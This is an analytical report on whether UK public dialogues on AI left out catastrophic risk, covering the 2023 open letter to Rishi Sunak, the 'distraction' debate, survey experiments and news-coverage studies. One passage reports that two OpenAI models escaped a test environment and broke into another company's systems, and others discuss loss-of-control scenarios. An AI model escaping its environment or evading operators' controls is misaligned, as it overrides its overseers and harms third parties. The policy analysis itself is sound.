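| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes (surveys) | 2022, 2024 | Attitudes to particular uses of AI | None known | No speakers |
| Connected by Data (People's Panel) | 2023 | A verdict on AI during the safety summit | None | None of the seven invited |
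| Pop Stefanija and Heyman's research project | Reported 2026 | AI that rations electricity | Whether to use AI at all | None identified |
| University of Edinburgh | 2026 | AI infrastructure, adoption and governance | None beforehand; national security named afterwards as a gap | None identified among 13 |

"Unclear" means that a safety researcher may have spoken. The accusation of screening would be much weaker if an ethics-led convenor had invited one or had given catastrophic risk its own session. No clear example of either is known, even from 2025 and 2026, when the subject was familiar enough that speakers would have been easy to find. The record is incomplete partly because convenors don't publish everything, and a one-hour talk can easily appear only as a name on a programme.

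Most of the dialogues in the table also had remits too narrow to produce a counter-example. A fair count would include only dialogues that covered AI in general and whose speakers are on record, which leaves the People's Panel and the Edinburgh Exchange. Neither had a speaker known to specialise in catastrophic risk. This fits the charge about speakers, but two dialogues are a very small sample, and one of the two convenors is hardly an ethics organisation.

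The standing citizens' assembly on "AI and society" that Edinburgh recommends would be a better test of whether convenors screen out catastrophic risk. Its organisers couldn't blame a narrow remit or a shortage of time for leaving the topic out, and if they published their programme in advance, anyone could check whether it was included.

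## Did civil-society groups call catastrophe talk an industry distraction?

On 30 October 2023, the day before the People's Panel began its sessions in London, its convenor, Connected by Data, published an open letter criticising the safety summit for dwelling on existential risk. It had organised the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free speech online. More than 100 organisations, campaigners and experts signed it. Of all the evidence, this letter brings a named convenor closest to the third form of the charge, that catastrophic risk is a story the industry tells to distract from present harms.

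### The letter to Rishi Sunak

The TUC published the full text, which is 14 sentences addressed to Sunak, then prime minister. The signatories complained most about who was invited. They wrote that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers AI affects most, that it was a "closed door event", and that civil society's part in it was "selective and limited". They wanted these groups to take part as equals.

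They also listed harms they thought the summit neglected: algorithms firing people and profiling them unfairly for loans, police using discredited prediction methods, and a few large companies squeezing out artists and small businesses. Their complaint about whose interests the summit served is much shorter, mainly a remark that frontier systems were "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".

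Only one of the 14 sentences mentions existential risk. In it, the signatories call the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI. "Overly" is an objection to how much attention the risk was getting. "Speculation", "remote" and the quotation marks around "existential risks" show that the signatories doubted it, but they stopped short of denying it. They even argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", which would be an odd thing to promise if they thought there was nothing to manage. (They didn't say whether those future risks included extinction.)

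The signatories don't use the word "distraction" in the letter or claim that companies invented or exaggerated the danger. They mention the companies' interests in the same sentence as the risk but don't say how the two are connected. A suspicious reader will take this as a hint that talk of the risk is a ploy. But it can also just mean that companies shouldn't write their own rules, and many people who fear extinction would agree with that.

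The press release, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), more bluntly summarised the complaint as a focus on speculative risks "instead of" threats in the here and now. The three coordinators added their own comments. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said the agenda's focus on "future, apocalyptic risks" obscured the fact that public bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias. Kate Bell of the TUC wanted a discussion of "immediate threats" and objected to leaving AI's future to "tech bros and politicians". Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data complained that "narrow interests" dominated AI policy and asked for a wider range of expertise, but didn't mention catastrophe.

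Amnesty International (2023), which signed the joint letter, urged the summit not to be led by "speculative discourses on 'existential threats'". Amnesty and the Open Rights Group both attacked the focus on catastrophe more sharply than Connected by Data did in its own comment. People who sign a joint letter usually accept some wording they wouldn't have chosen, and Connected by Data seems to have cared mainly about who got a say.

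The signatories were partly unfair to the government. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* reports that Sunak explained the summit's focus by saying nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but the consequences would be incredibly serious if it materialised. He may not have thought catastrophe much more likely than the signatories did, but they disagreed about what a government should do about a small chance of it. The summit also had a roundtable on AI's effects on society, and the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, named bias, disinformation and deepfakes as the first group of risks it would discuss. The complaint about who was invited was stronger, since a roundtable can discuss jobs or policing without including workers or the people being policed.

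### Three positions that are easy to confuse

Critics of catastrophe talk can argue that the risk is unreal, that it is possible but gets too much attention, or that talking about it serves the companies that promote it. The third claim is about who benefits, so a critic can combine it with either of the others. It can also be true if the danger is real, because a company can profit from a true warning.

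Clear statements that the risk is unreal are rare. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) quotes with approval one of the closest, a call by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna for science that "investigates real harms, not glorified press releases about existential risks". The phrase "real harms" implies that existential risks are not real, but in that sentence Bender and Hanna criticise press releases and don't argue that catastrophe can't happen. Melanie Mitchell went further when she said existential risk is "just science fiction". Neither comment was about a public dialogue.

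In the *Noema* essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that extinction through a rogue superintelligence is "not an impossibility". They think it extremely unlikely because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. They argue that a machine could do without us only once mining, shipping, chip-making and construction were all automated, and that each step towards that would give people a chance to notice and intervene. Until then, they say, a superintelligence would have good reason to keep humanity going.

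This is a reasonable argument against sudden extinction but a weaker one against loss of control, since a machine that needed engineers to run its power stations could keep them alive without taking orders from them. Richards and colleagues argue that talk of extinction is a distraction because legislators pass only so many laws a year, and will do less about surveillance, manipulation and unemployment if they treat extinction as a global priority. Richards and colleagues don't want research on extinction to stop, though, and they believe most of the people warning about it are sincere.

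In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the statement signed that May by Sam Altman and hundreds of experts. They accept that recent advances may have made it more likely that a future AI system will wipe out humanity, but they object to the words "global priority". They argue that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads who signed should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger is further off, as they think most signatories believe, they say more urgent harms should come first.

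The second half of that dilemma is less convincing, because some distant dangers need early preparation. Lazar and colleagues partly accept this, since they want governments to take precautions against risks that haven't yet appeared. They also hold a version of the third position, arguing that industry leaders had proposed regulations that would "further cement their power".

They then ask whether there is "anywhere, a democratic majority for creating such systems at all", meaning AI with godlike powers. A convenor who followed their advice would ask the public whether anyone should build superintelligence. Many safety advocates would welcome a panel on that question, and its members would almost certainly hear what might go wrong. Someone can therefore believe that extinction gets too much attention and still want the public to discuss the technology that might cause it.

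Jecker and colleagues, in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, combine the second and third positions. They argue that talk of extinction attracts headlines and so diverts attention from immediate threats, and that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they guide public debate on ethics, because their companies profit from AI. But they recommend taking existential risk "seriously alongside other urgent ethics concerns".

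Their examples don't fit this conclusion well. They open with a Buddhist tale in which a hare mistakes a falling fruit for the end of the world and starts a stampede, which suggests the danger is imaginary. They also complain that most discussions of extinction from AI leave out other threats to humanity, although the 2023 statement they quote mentions pandemics and nuclear war. Their point about proportion is better. It seems inconsistent to halt AI because it might end humanity while doing little about nuclear weapons, though a safety advocate could reply that governments should do more about both.

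An article that The Conversation published after the summit is especially useful because its authors checked their complaint against the summit's outcome. They write that they "do not dismiss the possibility of AI running amok", but they thought the risk received exaggerated attention compared with climate change, nuclear war and AI's other harms. They also worried that calling the subject "safety" would turn regulation into a technical matter for experts. After finding human rights, fairness, privacy and accountability in the Bletchley Declaration, they concluded that their worries had been "somewhat misplaced".

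This is also evidence against part of the open letter, whose signatories had made a similar complaint two days before the summit opened. The paper still calls for much more public deliberation about AI, which was the signatories' other demand.

### Who benefits from the distraction argument?

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, made the most direct accusation against the industry. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives have found a new method, drawing attention to terrible things their products might do one day so that the harm the products do now looks small and only the makers seem able to control them.

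His evidence is mostly about timing. Elon Musk and other executives backed the March 2023 call for a pause, but none observed it. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which threatened their profits. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and moments later praised voluntary rules designed by American AI companies.

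This makes the theory plausible but falls well short of proof. Historians know a lot about what tobacco executives intended because lawsuits exposed the companies' internal papers. Kayser-Bril has no such papers, and he thinks it more likely that AI executives noticed how well the story worked than that they planned it together. He also exaggerates how new the worry was to governments. He cites 2016 as a time when US official documents didn't list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but that year the White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* described the fear that superintelligent machines could leave humans extinct. It also advised that such fears should have little effect on policy, so he is right that officials gave them less weight then.

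AlgorithmWatch's formal position is milder. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (September 2025), Müller and Spielkamp wrote that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but that speculation about superintelligence gets too much attention. They object in particular to a calculation common in longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. In this calculation, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by an almost infinite number of future people, outweighs any present violation of human rights. The objection is serious, but it doesn't apply to people who worry about catastrophe purely for the sake of those alive today.

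Müller and Spielkamp also argue that extinction is a convenient worry for companies, because their profits are safe if AI remains under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. But this argument leaves out what people propose to do about the risk. A pause on frontier development would cost an AI company a great deal of money, even if AI never got out of control.

Other companies had an interest in playing catastrophe down. On the summit's first day, *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns* (Forrest, 2023) reported that Clegg, a Meta executive, didn't want "proximate challenges" to be "crowded out" by speculative and somewhat futuristic predictions. He was making the distraction argument in almost the same terms as the open letter. Clegg wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Meta had released its Llama 2 model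 openly that July, so strict rules on powerful models would have been awkward for it.

According to OpenUK (2023), Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, openly argued that the focus on existential threats was misguided and would lead to over-regulation that harmed open-source AI. About 150 supporters of open-source AI, including both men, signed a statement to that effect. Mozilla published the statement, which called open AI "an antidote, not a poison". Mozilla had also signed the letter to Sunak, and its foundation helped to fund the People's Panel. This doesn't make Mozilla insincere about discrimination or surveillance, but if companies' interests are a reason to distrust warnings of extinction, they are equally a reason to be careful with dismissals of the risk.

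Ng suspected the opposite motive in other companies. Hogg quotes him saying that many large firms would find it convenient not to compete with open-source models. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, answered that he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat. His case shows that at least some of the alarm is sincere, although a company can still take advantage of a sincere scientist's warning. Google had people on both sides. Leaders of its DeepMind laboratory signed the extinction statement, while one of its vice presidents, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, co-wrote the essay in *Noema*.

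Some companies therefore benefit from talk of extinction and others benefit when governments ignore the subject, so company interests are very weak evidence of how large the risk is. A briefing paper for a public dialogue can fairly mention the first group, provided that it also mentions the second. Mentioning only the first would steer participants, even though the information was true.

### What the letter's organisers said by 2026

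In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). If the incident had changed how the letter's three coordinators viewed loss of control, their later statements should show it.

The best test is the Open Rights Group's report *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), dated 3 September in MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026). The report calls for human rights assessments before public bodies use AI, compulsory incident reporting and an independent regulator. In the group's announcement, *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott criticises the predictions of "cash furnace companies" and tells people in government to focus on harms and risks "that exist now".

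This sounds much like what was said in 2023, without the attack on "apocalyptic risks". But "risks that exist now" covers more than it did then. After Hugging Face, a campaigner could list AI agents that evade their operators' controls as a present risk without speculating about the future. Mackenzie-Gray Scott's subject was the public sector, so he had no particular duty to discuss such agents.

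The report's forewords depart further from the old argument. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson, mentions recent warnings from the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She argues that when the people profiting from AI ask governments to act, that should be enough to show that the time has come. In 2023 the letter's signatories had been suspicious because the companies were involved. Siân Berry, a Green MP, wants the Labour government to keep its promise of binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. The Open Rights Group didn't write these forewords, and Collins's own examples of harm are fraud, widening skills gaps and the copying of creative work. But the group was willing to publish her argument that the industry's alarm is a reason to regulate.

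The TUC continued to write about work. Its *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), dated 22 July, discusses jobs, pay and working conditions, and probably came too soon after the news to be a response to it. An undated TUC plan warns of "rampant inequality" unless workers have a say in whether and how employers use AI. A federation of unions would likely concentrate on these subjects whatever its officials thought about extinction.

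Connected by Data doesn't appear to have published any response to the summer's incidents. Its *Annual Report 2025–26* still gives its aim as giving communities a powerful say over data and AI, and it had recently helped to convene a symposium on public participation alongside the AI summit in India. According to its *Data and AI public engagement* page (2026), the organisation was always meant to be a five-year campaign and will close in March 2027. The closure could easily explain its silence, so the silence is poor evidence of what its staff think about loss of control.

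The coordinators' priorities changed little between 2023 and 2026, although their later texts contain less criticism of people who worry about catastrophe, perhaps only because the subjects were narrower. AlgorithmWatch became more critical, at least in tone. Kayser-Bril published his accusation seven months after its more careful position paper, though that was in April, before the incidents.

### From signing a letter to running a panel

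The letter predates the People's Panel in London, whereas Tennison and Davies wrote their remarks about fearful stories after it. The letter therefore shows that Connected by Data already thought existential risk was getting too much attention before the panel met, which makes it more plausible that the organisers saw no need for a session on the subject.

The open letter doesn't show that Connected by Data warned panel members against talk of existential risk, and the organisation published the members' request for safeguards against AI as a weapon of mass destruction. Cantwell-Corn, who spoke for the organisation on the letter, was its campaigns and policy officer, while Davies led the panel. In a small organisation each probably knew the other's views, but campaigning and running a panel are different jobs. A union can campaign for higher pay and still run an honest survey of its members.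 There is no sign that anybody gave the panel the open letter as a briefing on existential risk, which would directly support the charge of screening.

Statements by other critics are even weaker evidence, because Kayser-Bril, Bender and Clegg didn't run the People's Panel. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which advised the panel, wanted to broaden the meaning of safety without dropping extreme risks.

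The letter damages Connected by Data more through the standard it sets than through anything it admits. Its signatories told Sunak that a wide range of expertise would ensure that the public and policymakers "get the full picture". By that standard, the panel that began work the next day needed somebody who could explain why some researchers expect humans to lose control of AI, but none of its seven invited speakers specialised in the subject.

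## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

The distraction argument holds that talk of catastrophe crowds out discussion of discrimination, surveillance and job losses. A convenor who accepts it has a respectable reason to leave catastrophe off a panel's programme, but needs a different reason if the argument is wrong.

An opinion piece in The Wire Science argues that we could attend to both kinds of risk in theory, but that in practice "money and attention are finite", so putting speculative dangers first has a high opportunity cost. Both are finite, but time somebody spends worrying about extinction might not otherwise have gone to present harms. The argument also needs to specify which resource is scarce. It could be the public's concern, space in the news, funders' money, legislators' time or the hours of a single panel, and evidence about one of these is weak evidence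 about the others. For example, news coverage of AI can double in a year, but the length of a four-day panel is fixed.

Swoboda and colleagues instead examine separately each way in which talk of extinction might distract from present harms. Critics say that such talk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for it. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. Investment in generative AI, for instance, rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm about extinction.

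Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but accept that "some distraction" is possible. Someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, which someone worried about extinction may think does little good. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so a sceptical reader will want data as well as argument.

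### Five headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) has the best data on public concern. It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone between newspapers wouldn't affect the results.

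Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. Even participants who saw no headlines thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd if they took extinction literally.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

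| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few results will look significant by chance. The 0.42-point fall in perceived impact is the closest the experiments came to showing distraction. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 just missed the usual threshold of 0.05, and the fall didn't recur in the third and largest study. The only clear effect on immediate harms was in the opposite direction, so reading about extinction may have made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

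The paper's title is stronger than these results support. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write, more accurately, that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes also says that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Another limitation is that participants rated each outcome separately, so they never had to choose between them. A participant could give both extinction and bias nine out of ten. The researchers also asked people to rank the outcomes, which is closer to a politician's problem because one item can rise only if another falls. However, the published article is mostly about the ratings.

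### From headlines to days of discussion

Reading five headlines takes a minute or two, and the experiments measured opinions immediately afterwards. A panel member hears an expert in person, asks questions, argues with other members and goes home to think about it. The experiments don't show whether this would distract members from present harms more than headlines do, because they have more time to absorb the subject, or less, because they hear about present harms in equal depth.

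A public event at Harvard gives some idea of how much more a longer session can change people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, after one talk and a two-sided conversation, the audience's median estimate of existential risk if AI development continued unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who answered afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who already knew the subject well changed their views less.

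This audience had chosen to attend and was alarmed before anyone spoke, so a group picked by lottery might react differently. The figures also concern only catastrophic risk, and someone who moves from 50% to 70% on extinction may care just as much about biased policing as before. Still, a convenor who fears that one good speaker could change the mood of a panel has some evidence for that fear.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners' warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see how the story involves them. They report that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health, a pattern they checked by testing messages on 1,063 people. If so, talk of catastrophe is unlikely to draw much public attention away from present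 harms.

Talk of catastrophe could still distract institutions. A minister who remains just as worried about bias may give the only free slot in the legislative timetable to another issue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but considers the question open for agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

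### How much space catastrophe gets in the news

Most news about the dangers of AI concerns risks other than catastrophe. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered risks to society, such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9% covered legal matters and rights, including privacy and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7.2%. An article could fall into more than one category.

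A language model sorted the items, and in a sample the researchers checked, it had put roughly one in seven in a plainly wrong category. Only a much larger error would reverse the order, though. Environmental damage, at 1.9%, was the only present harm that got less coverage than extinction. Right-leaning outlets wrote the most about extinction and the least about the environment, which may reflect their politics more than any competition between the two subjects.

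In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same researchers sorted news from six countries into broader categories, and the gap looks smaller. In American outlets, 20.2% of articles covered discrimination and toxic content, while 20.0% covered failures of AI systems. But the second category includes both fears of extinction and ordinary faults, such as chatbots whose safeguards break easily, so we can't tell how many of those articles were about catastrophe.

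Shares like these show that catastrophe didn't dominate the news, but not whether it displaced other topics. Testing that requires looking at how coverage changed as catastrophe became more prominent. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined Swedish opinion articles from 2000 to October 2023 and found increasing emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. Sweden is a fairly demanding test, because two prominent voices in its debate, Max Tegmark and Olle Häggström, both worry about catastrophe. However, the sample was only 74 articles, so a few prolific writers could have shifted the trend.

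Total coverage also grew enormously. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), almost every AI-related subject got more coverage after November 2022 than before. Bias could therefore make up a smaller share of AI coverage and still get more articles. An advocate who used to be the only AI critic a newspaper called might still feel displaced.

Industry news is more likely than talk of catastrophe to crowd out coverage of present harms. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British media, which found that nearly 60% of articles on AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. That was long before the dispute over extinction risk, so warnings of catastrophe can't have been the original reason present harms struggled for attention.

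### An early check on the distraction argument

In December 2023 Erich Grunewald published an analysis of whether the new attention to existential risk had hurt efforts to address present harms. Swoboda and colleagues rely on it for much of their evidence, so the two analyses are not independent. Grunewald works on AI governance and says he is closer to the safety side. His data covered less than a year after the pause letter, which was too early for slow changes in funding or law to appear, and he considered none of his five strands of evidence conclusive.

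**Policy.** Grunewald's main example was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses when alarm about extinction was at its height. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy. The order is weaker evidence now because President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. But the rescission removed both its requirements for makers of the most powerful models and its civil rights protections, so neither concern gained at the other's expense.

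Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. In autumn 2025 he signed a milder law on frontier models and another on companion chatbots. These examples show that a legislature can deal with both present harms and catastrophic risk, but they would not include a harm that never got a bill.

Grunewald conceded that the Bletchley summit was some evidence of crowding out, since only one of its four roundtables on risk dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had explained that other international processes were better suited to bias and misinformation. He thought this reasonable, since an environmental summit would also concentrate on climate change rather than litter. The defence is fair, but a roundtable on loss of control still took a place at the summit that one on policing could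 have had.

Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero, including the effect on searches for the Ada Lovelace Institute. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, an American campaign against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk. Searches for "copyright", most of which have nothing to do with AI, fell by the same amount.

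Grunewald's table also shows a small fall of 0.1 for "AI ethics", with a margin of error that just excludes zero. This is a slight sign that talk of catastrophe displaced interest in AI ethics, the subject in dispute. But the model assumes that nothing else, such as a news event, drove interest in both topics, and Grunewald admitted that this was unlikely. The estimates are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

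Well-known ethics advocates gained followers on Twitter (now X) at least as fast during and after the alarm of spring 2023 as before. Emily Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker all saw sudden jumps. But people who followed Bender to watch her argue about extinction may not have learned much about discrimination.

In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Its grants to DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, also grew. Ten American philanthropies then promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

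Later funding strengthens this strand considerably. In October 2025 the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million fund (Broadband Breakfast, *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort*, 2025). Its concerns include democracy, labour and fairness. The MacArthur Foundation also joined governments and technology companies in Current AI, which started with $400 million for open and accountable AI and aims to raise $2.5 billion.

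Pledged money has not necessarily been granted. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026), dated 12 May, covers less than 4% of the fund's promised total, and $10 million of the announced amount was for an open call still to come. Rising totals also don't show what funders would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction, but they make it hard to argue that the money has disappeared.

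**Environmentalism.** People seldom complain that climate change distracts from littering or habitat loss, which might suggest that concern about a large, distant danger can coexist with concern about smaller, present ones. Grunewald, who made this comparison, also doubted it. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and arguably deserved some of the attention that climate change received. Its share of deaths has fallen over three decades in richer countries, but it might have fallen faster if climate change had received less attention.

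The evidence gives little support to the idea that talk of catastrophe has reduced public concern about present harms or funding to address them. The evidence on news coverage points the same way, but less firmly. The clearest case of catastrophe displacing discussion of present harms is at Bletchley, where the organisers had a fixed number of sessions, as a panel does.

### Three hours out of thirty

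Suppose a convenor plans a 30-hour panel on AI, about as long as the People's Panel, and a safety advocate asks for a three-hour session on catastrophic risk, or 10% of the time. The table shows an imaginary programme and three ways to make time for the session.

| Part of the programme | Original hours | Cut one subject | Cut everything by a tenth | Cut general talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How AI works | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
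| Work and public services | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Bias, policing and privacy | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Misinformation and democracy | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Talks for a general audience | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Writing recommendations | 6 | 6 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **30** | **30** | **30** | **30** |

If all three hours come from bias, policing and privacy, that subject loses 60% of its time, and an ethicist would be right to object. If every part gives up a tenth, a five-hour subject loses half an hour. If the convenor drops some general talks instead, present harms keep all 14 of their hours. The People's Panel had many hours of Fringe talks and could have made a similar cut.

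The objection is stronger for shorter events. Three hours on catastrophic risk would take up a quarter of a 12-hour panel and half of a six-hour day, so a convenor of either might reasonably give the topic 45 minutes or a page in the briefing pack instead.

A frightening session on extinction could take attention as well as time from present harms. Members might keep talking about extinction during the session on policing, or use one of their few recommendations on it. Journalists might then report that recommendation and ignore the others, such as one on welfare claims. A facilitator can bring a discussion back to its subject, but no one running the dialogue can control what the press reports.

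However, part of the session would also help with present harms. Members would discuss who should test a powerful model, who may switch it off and who pays when it goes wrong, and the same questions apply to a system that wrongly stops somebody's benefits.

A convenor could test whether discussing catastrophe draws a panel's attention from present harms. Before the panel begins, the organisers could divide its members at random into two groups, give one group the session on catastrophe while the other hears about something else, and ask everybody to rank their concerns that evening and again at the end. With a dozen members the result would be mostly noise, but several panels using the same questions could pool their answers. This would measure distraction over days of discussion, which the headline experiments could not do.

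## How do convenors defend leaving catastrophe out, and do the defences hold?

Talk of catastrophe doesn't seem to have much reduced public concern about present harms or funding to address them, so a convenor who leaves it off a programme needs a better reason than that it distracts from those harms. Few convenors have published one, because hardly anybody has accused them by name. This section therefore pieces together their defences from what they and their allies wrote for other purposes, and in places from what a sensible convenor would say if asked.

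### The summit had already given catastrophe the main stage

In 2023 the organisers of the AI Fringe presented it as a supplement to the Bletchley summit, which concentrated on frontier AI. A convenor can make a good argument from this that no single event has to be balanced, because public debate consists of many events. Ministers, scientists and company heads were already spending two days on frontier risk, with better access to the evidence than eleven lay people would get. Nobody at the summit was asking ordinary people about welfare claims or their jobs.

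The imbalance was real. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a summit that put long-term risk first. Most of the civil-society organisations in town weren't invited, so they met at the British Library. In a speech at the US embassy on the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, asked whether it isn't "existential" for an older man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his healthcare plan.

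But the British government also used the counterweight defence when it left bias and misinformation to other international forums. Each side left something out because somebody else was covering it, a defence that holds only for people who follow both events.

The People's Panel attended only the Fringe, apart from watching a recording of the summit's closing plenary. Even if the Fringe was entitled to argue one side, the panel's role was closer to a jury's, so it needed to hear both. Its members wouldn't have heard much of a case for alarm at Bletchley either, since the delegates were fairly relaxed about current systems. A summit can focus on a subject without anyone explaining to lay people why it worries some scientists.

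This division of labour also has a political drawback. If officials and companies discuss catastrophe in private while citizens discuss smart speakers, citizens get no say over the largest risk anyone has raised. Connected by Data had complained in its open letter that the summit was closed, so it would be odd for the organisation to rely on the summit to cover catastrophe.

The counterweight defence justifies the Fringe but only partly justifies the panel. It is a good reason to give catastrophe less time than work or bias, but a poor reason to leave out a speaker who could have explained it. The defence also applies only while there is a summit to balance, so it does not cover the Edinburgh Exchange of March 2026, which had no summit alongside it.

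### Only 3% of researchers put it first

A recent survey seems to offer convenors a simpler defence, that the experts themselves aren't very worried about catastrophic risk. In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers in 92 countries, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% answered with existential risk (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Karanam, who wrote the paper with four colleagues at University College London, called the result a "clear corrective" to media hype in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, published on the website of Responsible AI UK, a British research programme.

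A convenor could also cite other results from the survey. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). When researchers chose from a list of possible harms, their top three were the same as the British public's in an earlier survey: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. If experts and the public agree on what matters, a programme about those subjects looks neutral. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly recommend that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

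The weakness lies in the question, which lets respondents name only one worry. Suppose 100 researchers all believe that AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity, and all of them see fake videos online every day. All 100 might write "misinformation", and existential risk would get 0% of the answers. Their answers would show which worry came first, but not how likely they thought the others were. The question can also make extinction seem more likely to respondents than they think it is, because somebody who puts the chance at one in a thousand may still name it when so much is at stake.

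The other results suggest that the 3% figure is a poor guide to what a dialogue should cover. Bias was the main worry of 4.5% of researchers, privacy of 4.0%, inequality of 3.8% and environmental harm of 1.3%. A convenor who dropped existential risk because only 3.4% named it could hardly justify keeping inequality, which 3.8% named. Only 0.1% named the lack of public involvement in governing AI, which is the reason most convenors exist.

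The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They read 3,718 answers by hand and gave each up to three labels. "Existential risk" was a separate label from "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together the three come to at most 8.4%, or less if some answers carried more than one of them. Some people who wrote about malicious use may also have been thinking of weapons that could kill millions. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

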